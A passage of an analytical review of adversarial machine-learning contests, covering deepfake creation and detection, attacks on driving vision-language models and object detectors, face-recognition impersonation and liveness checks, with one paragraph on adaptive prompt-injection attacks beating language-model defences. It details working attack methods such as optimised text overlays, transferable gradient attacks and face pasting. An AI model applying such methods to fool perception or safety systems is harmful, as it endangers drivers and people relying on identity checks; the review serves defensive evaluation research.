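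The team that came second in detection had also come second in the face-swap track. It kept generating new fakes during training, some of them with FaceShifter, but did not use adversarial noise. The third-placed detection team had won the face-swap track. It trained its detector on fakes from FaceShifter and two other programs and added noise with the fast gradient sign method, so the detector learned from the same techniques the team had used in its winning face-swap entry. Competing in both tracks probably helped these teams, since they knew from experience which tricks worked.

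Detection was also easier because the creators were predictable. All three of the leading face-swap teams used FaceShifter, and the organisers noted that entries generally relied on a few open-source programs plus adversarial noise. Much of the final test would therefore have resembled the training data of a detector trained on this combination, but not of one trained only on the original fakes. This is the most likely reason for the gap between the best AUC of 0.94 and the median of 0.60. The teams did not publish tests with individual ingredients removed, so it is unknown how much each one contributed. The benefit was also narrow, as the contest's detectors did much worse on other collections of deepfakes.

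### How repeated submissions reveal the opponent

The organisers did not show detection teams the fakes they had to catch, but each team could submit up to ten times a day, or 70 times a week, and see its score. Teams could use these scores to test guesses about the fakes. For example, if a team adds FaceShifter images to its training data and its AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.85, it can infer that its opponents are probably using FaceShifter or something similar. If adding noisy images then makes no difference, the team can spend its remaining time on something else.

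By the final week, the 28 teams on the detection leaderboard had made 1,050 submissions, an average of about 37 each. Peng and colleagues concluded that detectors could still do fairly well when teams inferred or probed what the other side was doing. They considered this information more useful than blindly making the model more complicated.

The creators could probe too, and made 397 submissions in the fifth week. But their leaderboard used the detectors from week four, while the final ranking used the ones from week six, so they had tuned their fakes to the older detectors. The detection teams did not have this problem, because the creators had already submitted their final fakes.

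### DFGC 2022: video, human raters and less noise

In 2022 the organisers barred detection teams from training on fakes they had made themselves, a strategy that had worked the year before, unless they published the data during the contest. HanChen, the winning detection team, combined three networks and trained them on nine public collections. The creators also had fewer chances to experiment, because they could submit at most two entries in each of three rounds.

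The contest used video instead of still images. The organisers filmed 40 people, matched them in 20 pairs by gender, ethnic group and age, and asked the creators to swap the faces within each pair. Peng and colleagues list 35 entries from 11 teams, including three baselines of their own. Human raters and leading detectors scored the entries.

In the first round, no team beat the organisers' baseline, which they had made with the open-source program DeepFaceLab. JoyFang, the eventual winner, used the same program but adapted the face blending better to the lighting, then sharpened the result. The detectors gave its final entry an average score of about 0.50, midway between real and fake.

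Only four entries contained adversarial noise. Each came from a team that also submitted an entry without noise in the same round, so the two can be compared. The table gives each entry's points for fooling the detectors, out of 10.

| Team and round | Entry without noise | Entry with noise |
|---|---|---|
| JoyFang, round 1 | 3.17 | 2.04 |
| JoyFang, round 2 | 6.68 | 6.03 |
| JoyFang, round 3 | 5.04 | 4.44 |
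| Lio, round 3 | 2.39 | 2.76 |

The noisy entry did worse in three of the four pairs. The entries may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that noise was harmful, but there is no sign that it helped much. The team chinatelecom_cv got the highest score against detectors in any round, 7.77, with an entry that had no noise. It had improved its blending and used a program that raises the video's resolution.

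Peng and colleagues suggest that video compression weakened the noise. A change of a few brightness levels that fools a detector in a still image may be lost when saved as video, because compression discards fine detail. The organisers also compressed some clips again, either lightly or heavily, before giving them to the detection teams, to imitate what happens on social networks.

Other changes could have had the same effect. With only two entries per round, creators had little chance to find out which noise worked. Visible noise could also lower the human raters' scores. In the first round, JoyFang's noisy entry scored 3.0 out of 5 for video quality, while the other entry scored 3.7. Testing the same entries with and without compression would help separate these explanations, but Peng and colleagues do not report such a test.

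### Why the order of play matters

In DFGC 2021, the organisers let the defenders move last because in real life a fake usually comes first and someone tries to detect it later. This order fits a journalist checking a video that is already online, since the video stays the same and the journalist can use the newest detector. But on a website that scans uploads, the attacker moves last, because someone whose fake is blocked can alter it and try again.

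Defenders have an even greater advantage when they test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. They can adjust it until it stops those attacks, and no attacker can respond, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

Recent contests on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, lead to the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced, although a fixed set of attacks had beaten none. The researchers assumed an attacker with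 plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not that this takes little computing power. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 839 participants in which both sides could adapt. The organisers told attackers which defences were in place, then strengthened the defences for a second phase. When they later replayed attacks from the contest against a model trained to resist prompt injection, 32% succeeded, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks.

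## What have driving contests shown about attacks on machine perception?

Driving contests have shown that attackers can make a driving model misread a scene with fairly simple changes to its camera images. They have shown much less about whether such errors would cause a crash. The best-documented contest, at CVPR 2026, counted wrong answers from models that did not control a car. The AutoDriving contests at DEF CON counted crashes, but mostly in simulators.

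### How the CVPR 2026 contest worked

Zhang and colleagues based the contest on DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions and correct answers. The questions ask what is around the car, how those objects are moving, whether a collision is likely and what the car should do. Each of the two phases had 200 scenes, with six camera views per scene. One team, team_tong, counted about 1,600 questions in a set.

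In Phase I, from 27 March to 20 April, teams attacked DriveLM-Agent, a known model that some also ran on their own computers. In Phase II, from 27 April to 16 May, they received 200 new scenes, and the organisers added a second model, Dolphins, without telling the teams what it was. A team's Phase II score was the average of its scores on the two models, so an attack that worked only on DriveLM-Agent could earn at most half the points.

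Zhang and colleagues count 54 teams, but the winning team's section of the same report gives the number as 85. The larger figure may include teams that registered without submitting anything, though the report does not explain the difference. Twenty-one teams advanced to Phase II.

The teams received the correct answers along with the questions, and several based their attacks on them. This gave the teams a large advantage over a real attacker, who would not normally know which question a car's software was about to send to its model.

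### Why the order changed between the phases

The table follows the seven highest-scoring entries of Phase II.

| Team | Phase I rank | Phase I score | Phase II rank before removals | Phase II score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 5 | 52.02 | 1 | 76.63 | 1 |
| team_tong | 18 | 40.87 | 2 | 75.93 | 2 |
| team_Xuzhenyu | 2 | 56.39 | 3 | 72.32 | Removed |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 4 | 53.92 | 4 | 71.19 | 3 |
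| JNU_AdvML | 3 | 56.13 | 5 | 69.26 | 4 |
| team_hymeng | 1 | 56.81 | 6 | 60.63 | 5 |
| team_jielongzhao | 6 | 50.16 | 7 | 56.07 | Removed |

The Phase I leader, team_hymeng, finished fifth in Phase II, and team_tong rose from eighteenth to second. A team's place in Phase I was a poor guide to its place in Phase II, but the hidden model may not be the main reason, because team_tong rewrote its attack between the phases. Its first listed version, which resembled its Phase I entry, scored 45.90, and its fifth scored 75.93. Most of its rise probably came from these changes.

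The scores cannot be compared across the phases, because the scenes, the models and the entries all changed. All seven teams in the table scored higher in Phase II, possibly because Dolphins answered more questions wrongly even without an attack, which also earns points. The higher scores therefore do not show that Dolphins was easy to attack. The entries ranked 15th to 20th scored between 36.63 and 38.67, little better than the 36.71 earned by unaltered inputs, and the lowest scored slightly worse.

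Mixing the phases can also distort a team's account of what worked. The team WZBC_AbeLiuXL lists its official scores as it added one technique after another. The third score, 53.92, is identical to its Phase I result, and the last, 71.19, is its Phase II result, so the list probably covers both phases. The largest gain, from 53.92 to 62.26, comes immediately after the apparent switch. The team attributes this gain to choosing important questions and attacking the model's answers to them, but some of it may come from the new scenes and the second model.

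The two removed teams, team_Xuzhenyu and team_jielongzhao, were the ones that did not file a technical report in time. Every team below them moved up, so team_hymeng came fifth with the sixth-best score. The contest report does not describe the method used by team_Xuzhenyu, the only team with one of the three best scores in both phases.

### The winning attack: blurred objects and meaningless text

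MR-CAS did not use gradients from the contest's models. It altered only the images, in four steps:

1. A language model read each question and its answer, then guessed which object mattered, which camera showed it and roughly where it was.
2. The program blurred those areas.
3. It added the three lines of yellow text, each nine characters long, at fixed positions on every view, and made them more transparent where they stood out too much against a dark scene.
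4. It improved the strings with a genetic algorithm. This method starts with a set of candidates, keeps the best, and makes new ones by combining and randomly changing them. MR-CAS used 32 candidates and repeated the process for 12 generations.

To compare candidates, the team ran a substitute model on the original images and treated its answers as correct. The team then ran the same model on the altered images, and a language model scored how well the new answers matched the old ones. A lower score means a stronger attack.

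| Version of the attack | Judge's score | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Blur alone | 74.5 | 0.998 |
| Text alone | 64.7 | 0.930 |
| Blur and text | 54.4 | 0.925 |

Text added to the camera images did more damage than blur, and the two together did more than either alone. MR-CAS suggests that blur is too weak because the model can use evidence from the other cameras. Text on every view affects all of that evidence at once.

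The team also compared three kinds of text. The judge's score was 64.4 with meaningful words, 58.3 with random strings and 54.4 with optimised strings. The full attack also scored 54.4, so these tests evidently included the blur. Compared with blur alone, meaningful words lowered the score by about 10 points, random strings by 16 and optimised strings by 20. The 4-point difference between random and optimised strings is the least certain, because MR-CAS chose the optimised strings with the same substitute model on which it tested them. The team did not publish official scores for the separate versions.

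Random strings succeeded even though they have no meaning that could mislead a model. MR-CAS concluded that its attack works mainly by visual distraction. Zhang and colleagues suggest more broadly that driving models may rely too much on text in images. That explanation fits attacks that use words such as "road blocked" better than attacks that use random letters and symbols.

### When the words did matter

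The attack by team_hymeng relied on meaningful text. A language model read the questions and answers for each scene and wrote six short phrases about its objects and dangers, such as a possible collision. The team's program then wrote all six on every camera view in white letters. The boxes around the phrases covered 7.7% of an image on average.

The choice of words made a large difference in this team's official submissions. A mixture of phrases about objects, behaviour and risks scored 60.63. Phrases about behaviour and risks alone scored 53.38, and phrases about objects alone scored 44.62, only about 8 points more than no attack.

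These results are compatible with those of MR-CAS, since team_hymeng did not test random strings. The two teams also used different letter sizes, layouts and measures. Random text may distract a model, while relevant phrases steer it towards a particular wrong answer. Comparing both kinds of text at the same size and position would help to test this explanation.

How much of the image the phrases covered mattered more than where they were placed. With letters 16 pixels high, phrases scored 59.30 at random positions and 58.75 near the relevant objects. When team_hymeng put no more than four phrases on each of the four side views, the score fell to 41.17. Each score comes from one submission, so the half-point difference means little, but the drop of about 18 points is harder to dismiss.

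On a real road, a sign or sticker would usually appear in only one or two camera views, and the car would see it from changing angles. To write on all six views, an attacker would have to tamper with the car's camera feeds, and someone with that much access could probably do more direct damage. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic threat in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They placed patches in the scenes of CARLA, a driving simulator, and attacked three vision-language models, including Dolphins. All three were severely vulnerable, and the failures lasted over several frames, so the weakness of these models is not limited to text laid over the camera image.

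### The runner-up: gradient attacks built to transfer

The second-placed team, team_tong, changed the pixels with gradients from the known model. It allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels and took 400 steps per scene. At each step, it pushed the model away from the right answer and towards a chosen wrong one, such as a statement that the road was clear. Four techniques made the attack less dependent on the exact model:

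- It calculated the gradient a little ahead, at the point to which the previous steps were already carrying the image.
- It kept part of the earlier gradients, as in the momentum attack from NIPS 2017.
- It often shrank the image at random and padded the edges, so that the attack would not depend on exact pixel positions.
- It smoothed the gradient so that neighbouring pixels changed in similar ways.

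The program also kept the most damaging version it found along the way, in case later steps made the attack worse.

The score rose from 45.90 to 59.67 when the team introduced these techniques, but the team also doubled the limit on pixel changes and took more steps, so the separate contribution of each change is unknown. In a smaller local test, a limit of 32 levels scored 65.72, compared with 60.88 for 16 and 60.36 for 48. Beyond a certain point, larger pixel changes lowered the score more by reducing image similarity than they raised it by causing wrong answers. The team says that JPEG compression also weakened these larger changes.

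Another local test supports the winner's view that these models use the whole scene. When team_tong changed only the areas around relevant objects, its score fell by 15 to 18 points. Protecting only the pixels that show cars and pedestrians would therefore probably leave much of the weakness in place.

The team's short suffixes sometimes worked against its altered images. For questions about how an object was moving, the suffix "Stop." made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Stop", while the images pushed it towards "Stationary", a different wrong answer. Removing this one suffix raised the local score from 84.23 to 86.58.

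### What the overfitted version shows

The version of team_tong's attack that became too specialised to the known model gave questions about the car's own actions three times the basic weight. The team proposed a general rule for spotting this problem, but its evidence is weak. It subtracted the official score from the local score and treated the sign of the result as a test for overfitting:

| Version | Local score | Official score | Gap printed | Correct gap |
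|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 65.72 | 71.25 | −5.53 | −5.53 |
| Overfitted version | 84.23 | 62.37 | +21.86 | +21.86 |
| Final version | 86.58 | 75.93 | −10.65 | +10.65 |

A local score higher than the official one cannot by itself identify an attack that will transfer badly. The team says that this positive gap, which it calls a "sign reversal", is a reliable indicator, and in the printed results only the overfitted version has one. But the gap for the team's best version is printed with the wrong sign. That version scored 86.58 locally and 75.93 officially, a gap of +10.65.

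The local scores may not be comparable either. The team also reports 65.72 as the result of a test on 20 scenes and 86.58 as the result of a test on 50, while the official score covered 200. The team changed the weights of three question types at once, so its results cannot establish its claim that 2.5 is the highest safe weight for any type.

### How well did the attacks transfer to the hidden model?

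The third- and fourth-place teams also used gradients. WZBC_AbeLiuXL scored 71.19 while changing each pixel by at most 8 to 10 levels, less than a third of team_tong's limit. JNU_AdvML tried to disrupt the features inside the known model instead of its final answers. It focused on the part that passes visual information to the language model, reasoning that other models may share the same broad patterns even if they encode those patterns with different numbers. It scored 69.26 but did not publish scores with parts of the method removed.

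Four quite different methods scored at least 69 in a phase with a hidden model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks using general weaknesses transfer better. The published results only partly support this, because they give the average score for the two models, not the score on Dolphins alone.

The winner, MR-CAS, gained an average of about 40 points over unaltered inputs. If its attack had no effect on Dolphins, it must have gained about 80 on DriveLM-Agent. With an image similarity of 0.92, the highest possible score on either model was about 92, so DriveLM-Agent would have had to answer almost perfectly before the attack and almost entirely wrongly after it. It is much more likely that the attack transferred to some extent. team_hymeng's average gain of 24 points could mean a gain of 48 on the known model and none on the hidden one. Separate scores for the two models,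 with and without the attack, would show how much each attack transferred.

### From a wrong answer to a missed object

AdvML@CV (2026), the workshop that hosted the contest, describes vision-language agents as systems that combine perception, reasoning and action. The contest tested only the agents' answers, which did not brake or steer a car, so even perfect transfer would not show that a car was in danger.

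The questions that matter most for safety may have been the hardest to attack. WZBC_AbeLiuXL found that questions about road signs, collisions and safe actions often produced short, confident answers that were difficult to change. To compensate, it gave questions about signs and safe actions four times the weight of easier ones. A high average score could therefore hide a weaker effect on these answers, and the organisers did not publish results by question type.

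A missed object is closer to a driving failure. In 2024 the ROAM workshop at ECCV, another computer-vision conference, held a contest that measured such errors directly. The organisers asked each team for four square patches: one to hide a car, one to hide a pedestrian, one to make a detector report a car that was not there, and one to do the same with a pedestrian (ROAM, 2024). They added the patches to test images and ran five object detectors on the results. The teams did not know the detectors' designs.

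The separate scores are useful because a car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, while one that detects a pedestrian who isn't there may brake suddenly and be struck from behind. The teams did not know where the test images came from. The workshop's new dataset came from South American cities, particularly in Peru, and ROAM presented it as a source of dangerous situations and objects missing from existing collections.

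The organisers planned to print the three best teams' patches and test them in similar real surroundings, with different cameras and lighting. This would have addressed a weakness of the CVPR contest, whose attacks existed only in image files. The test design is good, but the contest page gives neither scores nor results from the printed patches, so the contest provides no evidence of how well patches work once printed.

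### From a missed object to a crash

Object tracking can make up for missed detections because it follows an object from frame to frame and keeps a record of it for a while when the detector misses it. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on object detection alone can succeed up to 98% of the time and still fail to affect tracking.

Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the tracker drops an object only after two seconds without a detection, so an attacker must hide the object for 60 frames in a row. If the attack works in 90% of frames, independently of each other, the chance of hiding the object for a given run of 60 frames is about 0.2%. At 98%, the chance is still only about 30%. Real failures are not independent, since a patch may work at one distance and fail at another. A patch that works reliably during the last few seconds before a junction could therefore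 be more dangerous than one with a higher average success rate.

The effect of a detection error also depends on the car's speed. A car braking firmly on a dry road needs roughly 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 55 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. If a patch hides a stop sign until the car is 30 metres away, only the slower car can stop in time, even though the detector made the same error in both cases.

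Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the whole driving system. Among the studies in the survey, which ran to 2021, only about a quarter of the evaluations covered the whole driving system, and for camera object detection the share was 7.4%. In comparable research on drones, all the attack studies tested the whole system. Lin and Bauer (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, have since tested patches on complete driving agents.

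### The AutoDriving contests: points for crashes

The AutoDriving contests included the car's behaviour in the score some years before the CVPR contest. Baidu held the first in September 2020 with 24 teams. A team from the University of California, Irvine won after 24 hours of competition, according to UCI's *ICS Team Takes 1st Place at Baidu’s AutoDriving Capture the Flag Competition* (2020). One task was to design a patch for a truck blocking the road.

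The contest moved to DEF CON in 2021. To score in the simulator tasks, players had to make the car hit something or break a traffic rule, as The Dark Tangent explained in the announcement. The tasks show what an attack needs beyond fooling a detector once:

- **Truck patch:** A white truck blocked the car's path, and players supplied an image to put on it. The car braked according to what its object detector found, and a video showed whether it hit the truck.
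- **Road graffiti:** Players placed a pattern on the road to mislead the lane detector. The pattern had to bend the detected lane in the same direction in enough frames, because otherwise the car would only zigzag.
- **False GPS signals:** Players had to move the car out of its lane while keeping each false position within a set distance of the true one. At the hardest level, the car also used LiDAR and motion sensors, so GPS alone no longer decided where it believed it was.
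- **Dangerous traffic:** Players drove another vehicle and tried to make the car mispredict its path and crash. The other vehicle's own path could not lead directly into the car, which ruled out simple ramming.

Of the more than 100 teams in 2021, 93 achieved valid scores. The University at Buffalo (2021) reported that its students came fifth in the world and first in the United States after practising on tasks from the 2020 contest. These figures show how many people could take part in such a contest, but ranks do not measure how often a patch caused a crash. Some tasks needed no machine-learning attack. In one, players examined LiDAR recordings to find which frames an attacker had altered.

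The organisers later made the simulated cars harder to fool. *Auto Driving CTF*, the 2022 announcement that number6 posted on the DEF CON forum, describes a task in which players covered a stop sign with a pattern to keep the car from stopping. The car had a tracker, so hiding the sign in a few frames would not be enough. For 2024, the organisers added situations from real driving records, such as jaywalking pedestrians and double-parked vehicles, according to DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF*.

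The organisers also planned tasks with real vehicles. The car would stand on a rack with a monitor in front of its windscreen camera, and players would change what the monitor showed. In the road graffiti task, a computer would calculate from the steering commands where the car would have gone. This would test real driving software through a real camera, but without the glare, rain and changing angles of a road. In 2021 the organisers relied mainly on simulators because of the pandemic and the effort of using real vehicles, and they announced the vehicle tasks again for 2022.

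The rules of the *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge* let entrants change the path of one other vehicle in a recorded scene, as long as it doesn't ram the car being tested or leave the road. The organisers turn the result into video, run four driving models on it and rank entrants by the models' average collision rate. The test is "open-loop", meaning a model's decisions do not change the video it receives next. A collision is therefore an error in a planned path, and it counts even if the model would have corrected its plan a moment later.

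## What have face recognition contests shown?

Face recognition contests have shown that attackers can make a recognition model mistake one person for another, and that software for spotting fake faces can do very well on a contest's own test data. The recognition model identifies whose face is in the picture, while a separate liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. An attacker usually has to get past both, so success against one does not show that the whole system would fail.

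### How an attacker forces a match

The recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two faces as the same person if the cosine similarity of their lists is above a threshold. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per face, but two are enough to show how an attack works. Suppose Anna's stored list is (0, 1), Ben's photo produces (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.5. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so the similarity is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. For Ben and Anna this is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the system doesn't accept Ben as Anna.

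Ben then alters the pixels of his photo until its list is (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to Anna's list is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the system accepts him as Anna. Its similarity to Ben's original list is 0.8, so it would also match Ben. A threshold of 0.7 would stop this attack, but it would also lock Anna out whenever bad lighting lowered her similarity to 0.65.

Ben's attack is an impersonation. In an evasion attack, a person instead tries to avoid a match with their own record by pushing the similarity below the threshold. Evasion should often be easier, because any change that makes the face less similar to the record helps, while an impersonator has to match one particular person.

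Attackers can also choose between altering the digital image and altering their own appearance. Altering the image works if a service accepts uploaded photos or if the attacker can inject a file in place of the camera's picture. Or they can wear a patch or an accessory, such as the patterned eyeglass frames mentioned in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). The pattern has to keep working as the wearer moves, but a liveness check may find nothing wrong because a live person is in front of the camera.

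In a presentation attack, Ben holds up a photo of Anna or wears a mask of her face. A more accurate recogniser offers no protection, because a good photo of Anna should match her record, so the liveness check has to catch the attack. The contests below tested altered images and presentation attacks, but none required entrants to wear anything.

### MLSEC 2022: 90 impersonations

The face recognition track of MLSEC 2022 tested only the recogniser. Entrants received photos of ten celebrities and had to alter them so that the model mistook each celebrity for each of the other nine, which made 90 attacks. They could send the model as many images as they liked, and for each one they saw two scores from 0 to 1: "confidence", the probability that the model gave to the target person, and "stealthiness", a measure of structural similarity to the original photo.

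Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* defines a successful attack as one in which the model recognised the target and stealthiness was at least 0.5. The organisers ranked entrants by total confidence (maximum 90) and used stealthiness only to break ties. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), a review by one of the organisers, reports 891,640 requests to the face recognition system but not the number of entrants.

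The table uses the final scores from Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), with stealthiness averaged over the 90 images.

| Place | Entrant | Total confidence | Average stealthiness | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | 89.999912 | 0.60 | Pasted face, then small changes to square areas |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | 89.999494 | 0.54 | Gradient attack on several surrogates |
| 3 | Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | 89.998329 | 0.64 | Pasted face |
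| 4 | Jérôme Rony | 89.984533 | 0.68 | Gradient attack on a surrogate |
| 6 | Ryan Reeves | 89.029803 | 0.59 | Face swap |

Meinke pasted part of the target's photo into the original and blended the two. The model did not accept this at first, so he optimised the result and later added Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square areas of the image within a set limit. In his write-up, which Adversa AI quotes, Meinke says he spent several hours on an improvement of 0.0005%. He made more queries than anyone else.

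Bunzel and Graner adjusted the position, size, rotation and transparency of the pasted face, using a program that chose new settings based on the results of earlier tries. *Face Pasting Attack* reports that a first success took about 8 queries per image on average, though they used 200 per image to raise their score.

Bunzel and Graner also tried a gradient attack on one surrogate model, but it failed completely against the contest's model, which gave the target an average confidence of 0.0037 and never more than 0.22. Zhao's team got their attack to transfer by attacking several surrogates together. Rony sampled many patches of the image at each step and averaged the results, so that the attack would work whichever part the system cut out as the face. Bunzel and Graner had built their attack on a single crop, which may be one reason it did not transfer.

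### What the MLSEC scores measured

If Anna's face is pasted into a photo of someone else, a model that answers "Anna" is not entirely wrong, because her face is in the picture. A person would notice the second face at once, but the stealthiness score often did not reflect it. When Bunzel and Graner pasted the face at the edge of the picture, with up to half of it cut off, the score could come close to 1. They suspect that the measure compared only the area around the original face.

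Rony's entry is better evidence of a weakness in the recogniser, because he was the only entrant who did not try to combine two people's photos. He needed only a few hundred requests, and his average confidence was still above 0.999. His images also had the best stealthiness in the table, but the rules gave no credit for this.

Under the rules, entrants had good reason to submit conspicuous images. Bunzel and Graner found that they could raise their total stealthiness by about 20 points, or 0.22 per image, while losing only 0.03 in total confidence, but that loss would have put them behind Rony. CUJO AI accepted that a future contest could make more use of the stealthiness score.

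The contest also gave attackers more help than a careful service would. It showed them the exact confidence after every try and didn't lock them out after repeated failures. Methods such as Meinke's, which depend on many small improvements, would be much harder to use against a login page that showed only "yes" or "no". Attacks built on surrogates depend less on this feedback.

### Defending the recogniser in 2025

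In 2025, Tremoço and colleagues ran a contest that tested defences against altered images. In one track, teams built recognisers that had to keep working under attack, and in the other they built detectors to tell altered photos from clean ones. The organisers received ten requests for the data and published results for the top five teams.

Teams trained on ten kinds of attack. The private test used four, three of which were new to them. Two, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, use gradients to add noise. The other two visibly damage the image, by laying a grid of black lines over it or by changing the part of each pixel value that most affects brightness. The organisers built all the attacks without access to the teams' models, using ArcFace, a public recogniser, as a surrogate. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the two best recognisers.

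| Goal and attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Evasion, changed pixel values | 81.8% | 99.95% |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% |

The winner, Team-Roma, included Bunzel and Graner. Its defence was to blur each photo slightly before recognition, which removes some fine noise but leaves thick black lines in place. Gradient Ascent used a second network to restore the image first, and did better against PI-FGSM but worse against the other attacks. Part of Team-Roma's lead came from recognising unaltered photos more accurately, with an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 12.9% for Gradient Ascent.

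Evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation against these two recognisers with both gradient methods. Tremoço and colleagues say that evasion was more damaging across all teams, but in their results for SaeidUCC, impersonation was more damaging with the same two methods. That recogniser had an error rate of 39% even on unaltered photos, so it is a poor test of their claim.

In the detection track, the winning team, BioLab, trained a small network to identify each of the ten attacks, then added up the scores for all ten to decide whether an image had been altered. It missed 0.19% of the altered photos and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Team-Roma's detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the clean photos but missed 8.7% of the altered ones. Its AUC was 0.989 overall but only 0.773 against the black grid, which was not in the training data.

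The organisers did not adapt their attacks to the teams' defences, so an attacker who knows about Team-Roma's blur and looks for changes that survive it may succeed more often than SI-FGSM, which had low success rates.

### Two ways for a liveness check to fail

Liveness contests usually rank detectors by the average of two error rates: the share of attacks accepted (APCER in the ISO standard) and the share of real people rejected (BPCER). A detector that accepts 10 of 1,000 attacks and rejects 40 of 1,000 real people has rates of 1% and 4%, so its average error is 2.5%.

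The Chinese Academy of Sciences' series of contests covered only presentation attacks until 2024, when the organisers added digital attacks. The 2019 edition used recordings of 1,000 people, and the 2021 edition used 225 masks. The 2023 edition, on surveillance footage, drew 180 teams, 37 of which reached the final.

### The 2024 Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge

Teams in the 2024 contest had to build software to detect both presentation attacks, such as a photo held up to the camera, and digitally altered faces. The dataset had 28,706 videos of 1,800 people: 1,800 real videos, 5,400 of presentation attacks and 21,506 of digital attacks, which included deepfakes and adversarial examples. The organisers made every type of attack for every person so that a model could not learn to associate particular people with fakes. Teams received one cropped frame from each video, with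 a file name that did not reveal the type of attack.

The contest had three tests:

- In the first, the training and test images contained all the kinds of attack.
- In the second, teams trained on digital attacks and had to catch presentation attacks.
- In the third, they trained on presentation attacks and had to catch digital ones.

More than 130 teams registered, and 13 reached the final. From 1 to 22 February, teams could submit predictions for a development set and see their scores. They then had until 3 March to submit predictions for the test set. The organisers reran the finalists' code and ranked them by the average of the two error rates. The table gives results from *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*.

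| Rank | Team | Attacks accepted | Real faces rejected | Average error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTFace | 0.93% | 3.75% | 2.34% | 0.997 |
| 2 | SeaRecluse | 0.40% | 6.47% | 3.44% | 0.966 |
| 3 | duileduile | 5.52% | 5.50% | 5.51% | 0.987 |
| 4 | BSP-Idiap | 9.36% | 23.07% | 16.23% | 0.963 |
| 5 | VAI-Face | 0.26% | 34.01% | 17.13% | 0.878 |
| 7 | SARM | 0.50% | 53.89% | 27.20% | 0.983 |

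SARM's detector ranked real and fake faces almost as well as duileduile's, but it rejected more than half of the real faces. The organisers set each threshold where the two error rates were equal on the development images, and SARM's threshold evidently did not suit the test images. In LivDet-Face 2021, a contest from another series, teams had to deal with this themselves by scaling their scores from 0 to 100 so that anything below 50 meant an attack, according to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions*.

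SeaRecluse's AUC may understate how well its detector ranked the faces. The AUC is exactly 100% minus the team's average error, as it would be if the detector had answered only "real" or "fake" without giving finer scores.

### How the leading teams prepared for unseen attacks

MTFace, a team from the Chinese company Meituan, imitated the attacks missing from its training data. When it had no presentation attacks to train on, it added moiré patterns, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen. When it had no digital attacks, it changed the colour and shape of a real face and blended the result back into the photo. It also gave real faces more weight in the second and third tests. In the second, they made up only a seventh of the training images.

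The other two leading teams relied on similar preparation. SeaRecluse shrank some training images to imitate low quality, choosing real faces for one test and fakes for another. It also trained on the development images, although the rules limited training to the training set. duileduile first hid parts of each image and trained its network to fill them in, then added noise and moiré patterns while training it to spot fakes.

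The organisers concluded that larger models often do better, but the ranking offers limited support for this. MTFace won with ResNet-50, a fairly small and old network, while VAI-Face came fifth with a large DINOv2 model. MTFace's imitated attacks probably mattered more than the size of its network, but the team's description gives no results without them. The published scores also combine the three tests, so readers cannot separate a team's success against unfamiliar attacks from its success against familiar ones.

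### Near-perfect scores in 2025

*UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor. Its dataset covers 2,875 people and 54 types of attack, 14 physical and 40 digital, with 679,097 fake videos. Teams trained their models on simpler attacks and faced more advanced ones in the test. Twelve of the 137 teams reached the final.

Facevengers, from Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, won with an average error of 0.144%. TeleAI scored 0.178%, AKLab 0.53%, and the last-placed finalist 32.81%. The winning team used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to extract features that describe what is in the picture, which helps detect masks. To find digital fakes, the team ran real images through a network that compresses and rebuilds them. The rebuilt images look almost the same but contain traces of artificial generation, so the detector had to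 learn those traces instead of differences in subject or background. *A Generalizable Face Security Detection Method* (2025) describes the same combination of CLIP features and rebuilt images.

AKLab's method would not work at a door or in a banking app, where an ordinary liveness check has to judge each person as they arrive. The team started with 13 real faces from the development set, labelled the 100 test images with the closest features as real, and labelled the rest as fake. This requires a large batch of images to compare at once.

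AKLab's success also suggests that the test set contained only about 100 real faces. If so, rejecting one more real face would have raised a team's average error by about half a percentage point, more than the gap between first and third place. Facevengers' overall accuracy of 99.71% is consistent with rejecting no real faces and accepting about 0.29% of the attacks. That is an excellent result against the contest's fakes, but about 100 real faces are too few to show how often such a detector would reject genuine customers.

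### Liveness checks with real users

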